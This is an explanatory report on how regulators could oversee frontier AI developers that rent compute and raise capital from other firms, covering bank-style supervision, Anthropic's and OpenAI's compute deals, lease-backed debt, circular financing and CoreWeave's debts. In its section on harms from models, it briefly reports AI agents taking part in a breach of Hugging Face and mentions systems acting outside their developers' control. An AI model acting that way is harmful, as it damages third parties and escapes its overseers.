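# Oversight of AI developers that depend on compute and capital supplied by other firms

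## What does it mean to supervise an AI developer that others supply and fund?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them rent most of their compute (the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run models) from other firms, and raise money from investors, lenders and sometimes the suppliers themselves. Public debate about overseeing these developers has mostly concerned their models, with much less attention to their suppliers and funders. If a supplier or funder ran into trouble, the developer's work could stop, and an AI regulator would normally have no authority over either of them.

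Suppose a country's AI regulator can read a developer's internal safety tests, sit in on its meetings and hold back a model that worries its inspectors. The model runs in a building owned by a data-centre company, which borrowed heavily to buy the chips and is relying on the developer's rent to repay the loan. If the data-centre company misses an interest payment, its lenders can demand new terms or try to seize the chips, even though nobody has broken a safety rule. The inspectors have no right to see the data-centre company's accounts and no standing to contact the lenders, so they may well learn of the trouble from a newspaper, at the same time as the developer's customers.

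The example is invented, but central bankers already worry about this kind of financing. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that on 26 November 2026 the Bank described the funding of the AI build-out as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular funding, a supplier funds a customer, which then spends the money on that supplier's products.

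### Supervision, rules and audits

A fixed rule sets out in advance what a company must do, such as publish a safety policy before releasing a model. An audit checks from time to time whether the company did it. Supervision is a continuing relationship. Peter Wills gives the definition that fits best here in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. He says supervisors have both access to information that the company has not made public and discretion over what to do about it.

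Access means that officials can read internal documents, interview staff at any level, observe meetings and ask for more data without opening a formal investigation. Discretion means that they can choose how to respond, whether with informal advice, required changes, delayed launches or enforcement. Access and discretion depend on each other. Officials have to choose which document to ask for next, and a company has little reason to be forthcoming with an official who can do nothing about a refusal.

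A rule might require a developer to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release. The developer could run the test, file the result and pass its audit. A supervisor who has spent a year around the company might notice that its engineers were using the model for internal work months before anyone tested it, and ask why. Wills counts being able to discover such unpublicised uses among the main attractions of supervision.

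His scheme for AI would start with a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with computing power above a set threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would then receive regular reports and later make more pointed requests. In the early years they might do little more than spread good safety practice among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

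Wills acknowledges that supervision has drawbacks. Officials can use their discretion arbitrarily. They can become too deferential towards firms that pay far better than the government does, or so zealous that they block useful products. Companies cannot always tell what compliance requires. A supervisor's files are also a good target for hackers because they are full of technical secrets. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should supervise only where no other kind of regulation can meet the objective, where the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

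This kind of supervision comes from banking, where bankers and politicians have never settled how much discretion supervisors should have. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, points out that Congress charged the US banking agencies with keeping banks "safe and sound" but never specified how safe. Congress could hardly have meant perfectly safe, since a bank that takes no risk makes very few loans. Examiners therefore relied on their own judgement, which the agencies restricted in 2026. According to FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*, Federal Reserve staff may now take enforcement action over an unsafe practice only if they believe it creates "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the bank's finances. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that cyber risk is hard to quantify. That objection would apply more strongly to a new AI model,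 which has no loss history.

The supervisors Wills proposes would collect information about developers' activities, safety measures and test results, along with documents about what models can and cannot do. His list does not include cash, debts or compute contracts. He warns against "mission creep" into areas that other regulators handle better, which is sensible advice provided some other regulator does handle them.

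### The vocabulary of bank oversight

A prudential supervisor checks whether a financial firm can absorb losses and pay its debts as they fall due. Those are separate tests. Solvency is having assets worth more than debts; liquidity is having the cash when a payment falls due. A firm can pass either test and fail the other, as two invented firms show (cash counts among the assets of both):

- Firm A has assets of $100 billion, debts of $60 billion and $5 billion in cash, with $10 billion due on Friday. It is solvent but illiquid.
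- Firm B has assets of $50 billion, debts of $60 billion and $20 billion in cash, with $10 billion due on Friday. It is liquid but insolvent.

Firm B pays on Friday and looks healthier than Firm A, which misses the payment. But Firm A could repay everyone in full if it had a few months to sell assets, while Firm B does not own enough to do so.

A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, lends to a solvent firm when nobody else will, so it exists for firms like Firm A. A loan to Firm B would mostly help the creditors who get out first, and would leave the public with part of the loss. But on Thursday night the two firms can be hard to tell apart, because Firm A's $100 billion is only an estimate. The estimate would probably be even less certain for an AI developer, because much of its value rests on its models and on sales it hopes to make, while a bank's main assets are loans with repayment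 schedules. This is an inference from banking, and there is no known emergency loan to a frontier developer to test it against.

The prospect of a rescue also tends to make people take more risk, because they expect others to bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, US senator Schiff (2026) writes that AI investors may already be assuming a bailout like those of 2008, and he wants Congress to rule one out.

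If a firm cannot stay in business, an authority may be able to put it through resolution, a managed failure in which the firm's vital functions continue. For a bank, those functions include customers' access to their deposits. For an AI developer, the equivalent would presumably be keeping the models available to customers that rely on them, which requires somebody to keep paying for the compute.

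All of this concerns one firm at a time, whereas a macroprudential authority watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. In Britain that authority is the Financial Policy Committee, which meets "to identify risks to financial stability" and to agree on action, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). The reason for a separate body is that ten lenders can each look sound to their own supervisors even though all of them have lent against the same data-centre boom.

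Finally, the regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary around the firms and activities that an authority may oversee. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that when a congressman asked about AI in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "Our mandate is with the financial sector". His department had also been holding safety discussions with AI companies, but discussions with a firm do not give an authority the right to see its books.

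As of early December 2026, no authority appears to supervise AI developers prudentially. The closest equivalent is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which lets financial regulators designate technology firms as critical to finance and oversee them directly. According to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, the regulators have designated 19 firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI company. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expects AI companies to meet the criteria eventually but gave no timetable.

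Even then, the phrase "financial supervision" in the headline would overstate what the regime covers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that DORA is an operational resilience framework. It covers whether systems keep working and recover after a failure, so a developer could comply with it and still be within weeks of running out of cash.

Bank supervisors reach developers mainly through the banks that use their models. The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies have been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in the spring because of its hacking abilities, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, also spoke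 of guidance that regulators would apply to banks, Roland (2026) reported. Supervisors do not learn from either effort whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

### Three public concerns

Before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Senator Warren issued a statement that mentioned "existential risks to humanity", Americans' retirement savings and the stability of the financial system in a single sentence. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* quotes it alongside her appeals to the securities regulator and to Congress. Grouping these concerns makes political sense because one company prompts them all, but it is less helpful for deciding which official should do what. Harm from the models, harm to the financial system and loss of a service have different causes, and a developer can produce any one without the others.

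Harm from the models includes AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with weapons, and systems that act outside their developers' control. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A financially sound developer can cause this kind of harm as easily as a struggling one. The natural overseer is an authority whose technical staff can test models and, if necessary, stop a release.

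In the United States that authority barely exists. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, complains that the country has no licensing of frontier AI, no required testing before release and no legal power to halt dangerous work. The last claim is slightly overstated, since US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models for a time in June 2026, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The article also describes a plan, still under discussion that July, for an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers. The new body would report to the securities regulator, but it would vet the safety of models and would not examine anyone's finances.

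Disappointing sales are enough to harm the financial system, even if no model is dangerous. Lenders take losses on data centres, share prices fall, and funds that hold both the developers and their suppliers lose on both. The Bank of England judged in its November report that the financing made stress in one area more likely to spread to another, and put the largest data-centre builders' AI-related exposure above $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

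The financial risk from AI borrowing has mostly not materialised so far. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that major share indices had dropped by roughly 4 to 6 per cent over three months, but that spillovers to other markets had stayed limited. Macroprudential authorities and the supervisors of banks and other lenders are responsible for monitoring this risk. They can ask a bank how much it has lent against AI data centres, but they have no particular expertise in judging whether the models running there are safe.

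Losing a service hurts people who built their work around it, even if they own no AI shares and face no danger from the model itself. The best recent evidence comes from cloud computing, where a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026 and a Microsoft outage the next month lasted 24 hours. Neither began with an AI developer running out of money, so they show how dependence on a supplier leads to disruption but offer little evidence of how likely a developer is to fail. Responsibility for this risk falls on whoever oversees the customers, such as a bank supervisor for banks, or on an authority with direct powers over critical suppliers, such as the one DORA created.

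### One firm, several authorities

The concerns can also conflict. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June as a security measure, customers lost a working service even though there was no shortage of money or chips.

A longer stop could do financial damage too. If a safety regulator ordered a developer to halt its newest model for six months, the developer would lose the sales it expected but still owe rent on the data centres. Anthropic, for example, can reportedly cancel only about a fifth of its computing commitments. A data-centre company that depends on the rent might then struggle to pay its own lenders. Each authority could act correctly within its mandate and still make another's problem worse. The commitments may also affect safety. *Postpone* argues that they give a listed company a strong incentive against any pause, even one that its own safety researchers recommend. If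 so, a safety regulator who knows nothing about the contracts lacks information relevant to safety.

Who is responsible for the whole firm when different authorities oversee an AI developer's safety, money and compute? Whoever is responsible would need a whole-firm view, meaning a single picture of the developer's models, compute, contracts, cash, debts and owners. They would also need to be able to act on that picture, or to make others act.

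Few writers have addressed this exact question, though some have addressed closely related ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. This would let regulators oversee more of what a developer does, but it would not by itself extend to the firm that leases data centres to the developer or the bank that finances that firm.

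*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that funders, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of their money, cover and compute. Suppliers would then help to enforce oversight through contracts where the law gives a regulator no direct power. The paper acknowledges that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a developer facing a costly halt to its work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. It adds that the comparison with bank supervision breaks down across borders. A developer, its data centres and its lenders may well be in three different countries, so even a government that had settled how to supervise developers at home would still depend partly on foreign authorities.

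## What do frontier AI developers depend on, and who provides it?

A frontier developer that does not own its computing power needs other companies to provide chips, data centres, equity (money invested in return for shares), loans, and often guarantees that make lenders willing to lend. One company may provide several of these. In Ohio, SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is paying to build 8 gigawatts of computing capacity on the grounds of a former uranium plant. OpenAI will rent the capacity. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will supply the chips and has promised to guarantee OpenAI's lease, according to 徐 (2026), in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Liu and Mishra, in *Who's paying whom?*, put that guarantee at up to $105 billion and add that Nvidia is investing $30 billion in OpenAI and buying into the company that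 is building the site. If OpenAI stopped paying its rent, Nvidia could lose money as guarantor, shareholder and supplier at the same time.

### Chips and rented data centres

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It disclosed this mix in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The filing gives no percentages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so outsiders cannot work out how much capacity Anthropic would lose if one supplier stopped delivering.

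Frontier AI developers rent computing capacity from hyperscalers, the few very large technology companies that build and run data centres worldwide, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They also rent from neoclouds, smaller and usually debt-financed firms such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Replacing a lost provider would take time. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

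Anthropic could in principle keep Claude running through a compute shortage by cutting back its research, though it would still owe rent on everything it had leased. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went on training, research and internal use.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have signed

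Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic expects to have all the SpaceXAI capacity in December 2026, and the contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month from then on. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. On those figures, more than half of Anthropic's revenue would go to SpaceXAI, though revenue has been growing quickly.

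Outsiders cannot calculate the total cost of Anthropic's computing commitments with confidence because the company redacted it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the payments run until 2045 and cites two different estimates. MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier, confidential prospectus, and Anthropic can reportedly cancel only about a fifth of that total.

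Anthropic is in a much better position than the size of its compute commitments suggests, because it has a lot of cash. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five compute deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the providers have delivered everything. At that rate, the cash would cover those five deals for about 15 months even if Anthropic sold nothing.

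OpenAI has filed its listing papers only confidentially, so the terms of its deals have to come from company announcements. Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business daily, warns that such announcements mix very different kinds of figures. In October 2025, Microsoft valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion, which was an estimate of the stake's worth and not a cash payment. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

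Several of these suppliers were shareholders in the developers well before the current contracts. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

AI developers also depend on less familiar providers. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a company created solely to lease TPUs to Anthropic, and a neocloud, Fluidstack, that rents buildings for it. OpenAI uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe built for a project with the software company Oracle. The magazine Palladium reports that the main site has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

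| Developer | Compute provider | Size | Length | Suppliers' investment in the developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion, added in October 2025 | Not reported | Microsoft: about 27% | Világgazdaság |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | Eight years for the added part | Amazon: $50 billion announced, of which $15 billion comes first and the rest on conditions | Világgazdaság |
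| OpenAI | SB Energy, with Nvidia chips | 8 gigawatts | Not reported | Nvidia: $30 billion | 徐; Liu and Mishra |
| OpenAI | Oracle and Crusoe | 1.2 gigawatts | Not reported | None reported | Palladium |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon: $8 billion by late 2024 | Hindustan Times; FTC |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | None reported | Hindustan Times |
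| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion | Not reported | Microsoft: up to $5 billion | Világgazdaság |
| Anthropic | AI XPV Platform, with Google TPUs | Over 1 gigawatt, with $34.5 billion of debt behind it | Five years | Google: $2.55 billion by late 2024 | Epoch AI; FTC |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | 1.43 gigawatts, with $15.2 billion of debt behind it | Ten years at first for Fluidstack's own lease at one site | None reported | Epoch AI |

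The sizes cannot be added into a meaningful total. Amazon's figure for Anthropic is a minimum, SpaceXAI's is a maximum, and the figures for AI XPV and Fluidstack are amounts other companies borrowed, not the rent Anthropic will pay. Nvidia has also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which uses Nvidia chips in SpaceXAI's data centres.

### What the partnership contracts contain

The FTC can legally require companies to answer questions about their business, management and relations with other firms. In January 2024 it used this power on Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic, and its staff saw documents that are not public.

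Staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and some form of right to a share of revenue. The contracts left open the possibility of a cloud company later buying its partner outright. Developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services, and in return some got computing power at a discount.

The contracts also gave the cloud companies varying degrees of influence over how the developers ran their business. This could include board seats, a right to be consulted, or exclusive or preferential treatment. A developer that has promised to use only one cloud cannot simply move to another when the first runs out of chips. Even without such a promise, it might have to rework software built for one company's hardware. FTC staff listed these contractual and technical switching costs among the areas to watch.

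Cloud partners could obtain extensive information about a developer, including its finances, revenue, customers' usage and technical details of its models. Some contracts may also have let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams. A cloud partner may therefore already have a fuller view of the whole firm than any public authority has. But it would be a poor substitute for a supervisor because it also sells AI products, and the staff noted that it might use what it learns to compete with the developer.

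These findings have limits. The staff anonymised or combined many details to protect trade secrets, and they cautioned that a given term may not apply to every partnership. The companies supplied information only up to September 2024, before most of the contracts in the table existed. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

### How a lease becomes a loan

An owner of an office building can borrow against it more easily once a tenant has signed for ten years, because the lender can see where the repayments will come from. AI companies now do much the same with chips. Epoch AI describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems without paying for them up front:

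1. Anthropic commits to lease the systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this one transaction, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks.
3. AI XPV buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
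5. If Anthropic stops paying, the racks are collateral, meaning property whose sale can help to repay the lenders.

The lenders therefore rely on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips, and neither is fully secure. Anthropic has grown very fast but has no long record of steady cash flow, and a new generation of chips can make the old one much cheaper. If Anthropic defaulted, the lenders would also be selling at a bad time, because the slump that hurt Anthropic would probably have reduced demand for chips elsewhere.

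Broadcom, a chip company that profits as more TPU systems go into use, agreed to bear part of this risk through a guarantee that backs $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom lends no money upfront. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can either take over the lease or have the racks sold and cover the shortfall, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion is not guaranteed, and its holders are repaid last.

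A made-up default shows who would lose what. Suppose that Anthropic stops paying while the full $34.5 billion is outstanding, and that the racks sell for $15 billion. All of that goes to the holders of the guaranteed debt, who are owed $30 billion. Broadcom pays them the missing $15 billion, and the holders of the unguaranteed $4.5 billion lose everything. If the racks instead sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the unguaranteed holders would recover $2 billion. (In practice the sums would differ, because some of the debt would already have been repaid or not yet drawn.)

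Lenders charge more interest on the debt that Broadcom does not guarantee. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent, while the unguaranteed portion pays 8.5 per cent. Epoch AI calls this gap of 2.75 percentage points an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, since the guaranteed holders also get paid first. On $24 billion, the guarantee would be worth at most about $660 million a year.

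Google similarly supports the financing of the buildings. Across five sites, project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct data centres that Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to complete the buildings, after which Fluidstack starts paying rent on a ten-year lease with two optional five-year extensions. If Fluidstack fails to pay, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a payment towards the debt. In exchange, TeraWulf gave Google rights to acquire some of TeraWulf's shares.

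Google's guarantee at Lake Mariner takes effect only when the lease starts, so it doesn't protect the lenders if the building is never finished. That may be part of why the debt there still carries 7.75 per cent interest. The guarantee covers Fluidstack's rent, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google might have to cover that rent even though Anthropic is not the tenant.

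Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Investors put up nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. This is good evidence that the money is available, but weaker evidence that lenders trust AI developers, because Broadcom guarantees 87 per cent of the debt on the TPUs and the lenders were relying at least partly on its credit. Developers therefore also depend on Broadcom's willingness to keep giving guarantees. That dependence will grow if Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone succeed in their plan to support more than 20 gigawatts of deployments through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

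Nvidia has also promised several data-centre projects that it will cover the shortfall if their assets fall below an agreed value, 徐 reports. According to Világgazdaság, Nvidia has agreed to buy unsold capacity until April 2032 from CoreWeave, whose debts have worried investors, in a deal worth at least $6.3 billion. Business Standard notes that people in the markets have begun to talk of a "Bank of Nvidia".

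### Developers that own their data centres

Google and Meta also train large AI models, but they own much of the compute they use, and no landlord can end their access to data centres they own. They can pay for this compute partly with money from their other businesses, and if a data centre turns out to be too big, they can use it for something else.

Developers that own computing infrastructure also rely on lenders. Shin's *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* describes Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre, of which Meta owns 20 per cent and the investment firm Blue Owl 80 per cent. The project is funded by bonds with a term of about 24 years, which spares Meta most of the initial cost and keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its TPUs, although Meta can point to decades of advertising profits to reassure bondholders.

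Even those profits may not cover the owners' planned investments. The rating agency S&P expects six large US companies, among them Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, to invest about $1.3 trillion in 2027, nearly three times as much as in 2025, according to 徐. On 30 October S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative. Amazon had negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion over the year to September, and is arranging up to $80 billion of finance secured on the hardware it buys. Amazon's finances also matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both rent compute from it and count it among their investors.

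### Circular financing

When a supplier also invests in an AI developer, some of the money it invests comes back as payment for its products. For example, a chipmaker might buy $10 billion of shares in a developer, which then spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker would report $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit. Its cash would have fallen by only $4 billion and it would own part of the developer, but nobody outside the two firms would have paid for anything yet.

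This was a good deal for the chipmaker if the developer's customers eventually pay enough to make the shares worth having. In that case, the sales were as real as any others. Otherwise the shares become worthless, and the chipmaker's $6 billion profit and $10 billion write-off leave it with a $4 billion loss, as if it had given the chips away. FTC staff made a related point, saying that cloud companies may use "circular spending" to reduce how much they could lose on their partners.

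Loan guarantees bring outside lenders into circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker, instead of buying shares, guarantees a $10 billion loan that a data-centre company uses to buy the same chips. The chipmaker is then paid with an outside lender's money. But if the data centre's tenant fails three years later and the chips resell for $3 billion, the chipmaker owes up to $7 billion on a sale it reported years earlier.

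Actual deals are less circular than these examples. Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services. Microsoft and Nvidia together promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in November 2025, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion with Microsoft. In both cases the developer promised to spend twice what it stood to receive, so it has to find at least half the money elsewhere.

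Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, identified 972 investment links among 1,246 AI companies between 2021 and 2025. By value, 46.4 per cent of investment within the sector was in deals where the investor and the company it funded also did business with each other. Világgazdaság notes that the researchers counted the whole of each funding round, including money from unrelated investors. The percentage therefore shows how often investment and business relationships overlap, but is little guide to how much of the money returned to the investor.

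In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report a review of 14 circular transactions since 2023, which exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. They worry that if a company receiving the investment ran into trouble, its suppliers' expected revenue and the value of their stakes would both fall, which would also weaken the debt.

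Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* adds that about $320 billion of the debt was associated with the companies receiving the money, including debt that investors had guaranteed. The article also warns against adding the three totals, because a share purchase, a loan and an order for cloud services are different things. But comparing them shows that the equity is only about a fifth of the promised spending, so most of the $1.4 trillion will have to come from borrowing, other investors or people who pay to use AI.

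In April 2026 the IMF wrote that the effect of a slowdown in AI investment on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October, Vamvakidis and Wu listed an AI-led market correction as one of three increasing risks, though they did not predict that it would happen.

### The case for supplier finance

Suppliers have long lent money to their customers. Car makers have done it for about a century, and few people regard a car loan from the manufacturer as a sign of fraud. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements suggest that such lending may make sense in AI too, according to Világgazdaság, because a chipmaker may understand a developer's needs better than an outside investor does, and the developer secures capacity that is hard to get. Demand for AI is also real. OpenAI was reporting revenue of $2 billion a month by the end of March 2026.

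Long contracts can also suit long-lived assets. Palladium explains the principle behind project finance, in which lenders fund a single pipeline, toll road or power plant and rely only on its income for repayment: a building that lasts for decades should not be financed with a loan due next year. Railways had a similar problem in the nineteenth century, and American markets developed standard bonds, ratings and reporting rules as the tracks were laid. A railway financier's collapse helped to set off the Panic of 1873, but those tools survived and were used to finance later construction.

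Palladium doubts that a data centre fits this model as well as a railway does. Land, buildings and power connections can last for decades, but chips lose value with each new generation. It favours long loans for the buildings and much faster repayment for the chips. Anthropic's arrangements partly match this, with terms of five years for the TPUs and an initial ten years for the Lake Mariner buildings.

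The small number of customers is harder to fix. A large AI data centre may have only one tenant, whereas a toll road has thousands of drivers. At Abilene, OpenAI and Oracle abandoned an expansion of nearly a gigawatt after OpenAI revised its forecasts, even though the parties had drawn up the documents and secured the financing. Palladium argues that the project had no contract to compensate it for the change and no ready market for finding another tenant.

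Long leases also give lenders a tenant, the developer, that is committed for years, but the developer has few such commitments from the customers whose payments cover the rent. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, observes that Anthropic owes its cloud providers billions of dollars while its own customers can leave at any time.

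## How does trouble at a supplier or lender reach the developer?

A developer can get into trouble even while its models work well and its customers are paying. A troubled supplier may stop delivering compute, which the developer then has to replace at a higher price. Other suppliers may ask for payment in advance, investors may withhold funding, and sales may fall because the developer has less compute to sell. No frontier developer appears to have failed in this way, so the full sequence is inferred. Several of the steps have happened separately in 2026, most visibly around the neocloud CoreWeave.

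### The five channels

A neocloud that misses a loan payment probably won't shut down its machines immediately, because its lenders need the income from renting them out. Capacity still under construction is more vulnerable. CoreWeave (2026) expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, nearly three times its revenue, so it can keep building only if others keep financing it. According to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*, Gartner analysts predict that over 80 per cent of neoclouds will stop operating independently. That figure would include neoclouds bought by larger companies, and the customers of those neoclouds might notice little change.

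A developer that loses capacity may stop owing rent on it. The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) says in *CoreWeave* that the customer's duty to pay under CoreWeave's contracts depends on CoreWeave delivering. But replacement capacity may well cost more. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports CoreWeave's claim that rents for Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper chips rose 30 to 50 per cent in a single quarter. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, also said he could sell all of the company's capacity to waiting buyers. CoreWeave sells compute, so it has good reason to describe demand as strong. If the neocloud failed because demand for AI had collapsed, chips would be cheap, but the developer would probably be short of customers and investors.

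A supplier that can't borrow cheaply may turn to its customers for money. In November CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Its CEO, Michael Intrator, told analysts that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of the company's spending in 2027. CoreWeave isn't necessarily forcing customers to pay early, since they may be happy to do so for scarce chips. But paying early makes them something like lenders, because they could lose a deposit if CoreWeave failed before delivering. A financially healthy supplier might also demand a deposit or collateral from a developer that it no longer trusts to pay.

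Investors can hold back before they have lost anything. According to Business Standard, the Bank of England said in November that "stress at individual firms can affect financing conditions for similar projects", and that some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had become more selective about AI deals. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters, in an article carried by KSL, that investors were still willing to finance data centres far from completion but were demanding more compensation. A delay in funding can harm a developer as much as a refusal if its rent is due in the meantime.

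Revenue is the least documented channel. A developer short of compute might have to limit how much customers can use its models or postpone a new one, and dissatisfied customers can leave. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) attributes a stall in OpenAI's sales in October and November 2026 largely to the lacklustre debut of its GPT-6.2 model, so the stall is not evidence of what happens when a supplier fails.

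### An invented developer under stress

A hypothetical developer has $24 billion in cash. It earns $5 billion a month and spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, so it loses $3 billion a month. It expects another $20 billion from investors. With that money, it would have $44 billion, enough to last 14.7 months.

Then a neocloud that supplies 30 per cent of the developer's compute fails. That capacity cost $1.8 billion a month, and the replacement costs 50 per cent more, or $2.7 billion. The disruption reduces revenue by 10 per cent. Another supplier becomes worried and demands $6 billion up front, and the investors decide to wait. The table adds these events one at a time.

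| Event | Monthly loss | Money available | Months it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | $3.0 billion | $44 billion | 14.7 |
| Replacement compute costs more | $3.9 billion | $44 billion | 11.3 |
| Revenue falls | $4.4 billion | $44 billion | 10.0 |
| A supplier demands $6 billion | $4.4 billion | $38 billion | 8.6 |
| Investors wait | $4.4 billion | $18 billion | 4.1 |

The investors' delay does the most damage. On its own, it would have cut the developer's 14.7 months to eight. Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so 4.1 months is very little time in this business.

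The result assumes, among other things, that the supplier keeps the $6 billion as a deposit. If the money paid the next few months' bills instead, the cash would last about 5.5 months.

The developer could also decide not to replace the lost compute. If it made up the whole shortage by cutting research, and revenue still fell by only 10 per cent, it would lose $1.7 billion a month. That is less than it was losing before the neocloud failed, and its $18 billion would last more than ten months. But it would have to choose which research to stop, and it would train fewer models.

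OpenAI and Anthropic both have much more financial room than this. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI reported holding over $130 billion at the end of September. Anthropic has about as much in cash.

### CoreWeave in the autumn of 2026

CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Some earlier reported totals exceed $50 billion because they include leases. ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026) splits the June total of $51.6 billion into $35.1 billion of debt and $16.5 billion of lease liabilities. On those figures, CoreWeave's debt excluding leases grew by nearly $12 billion in three months.

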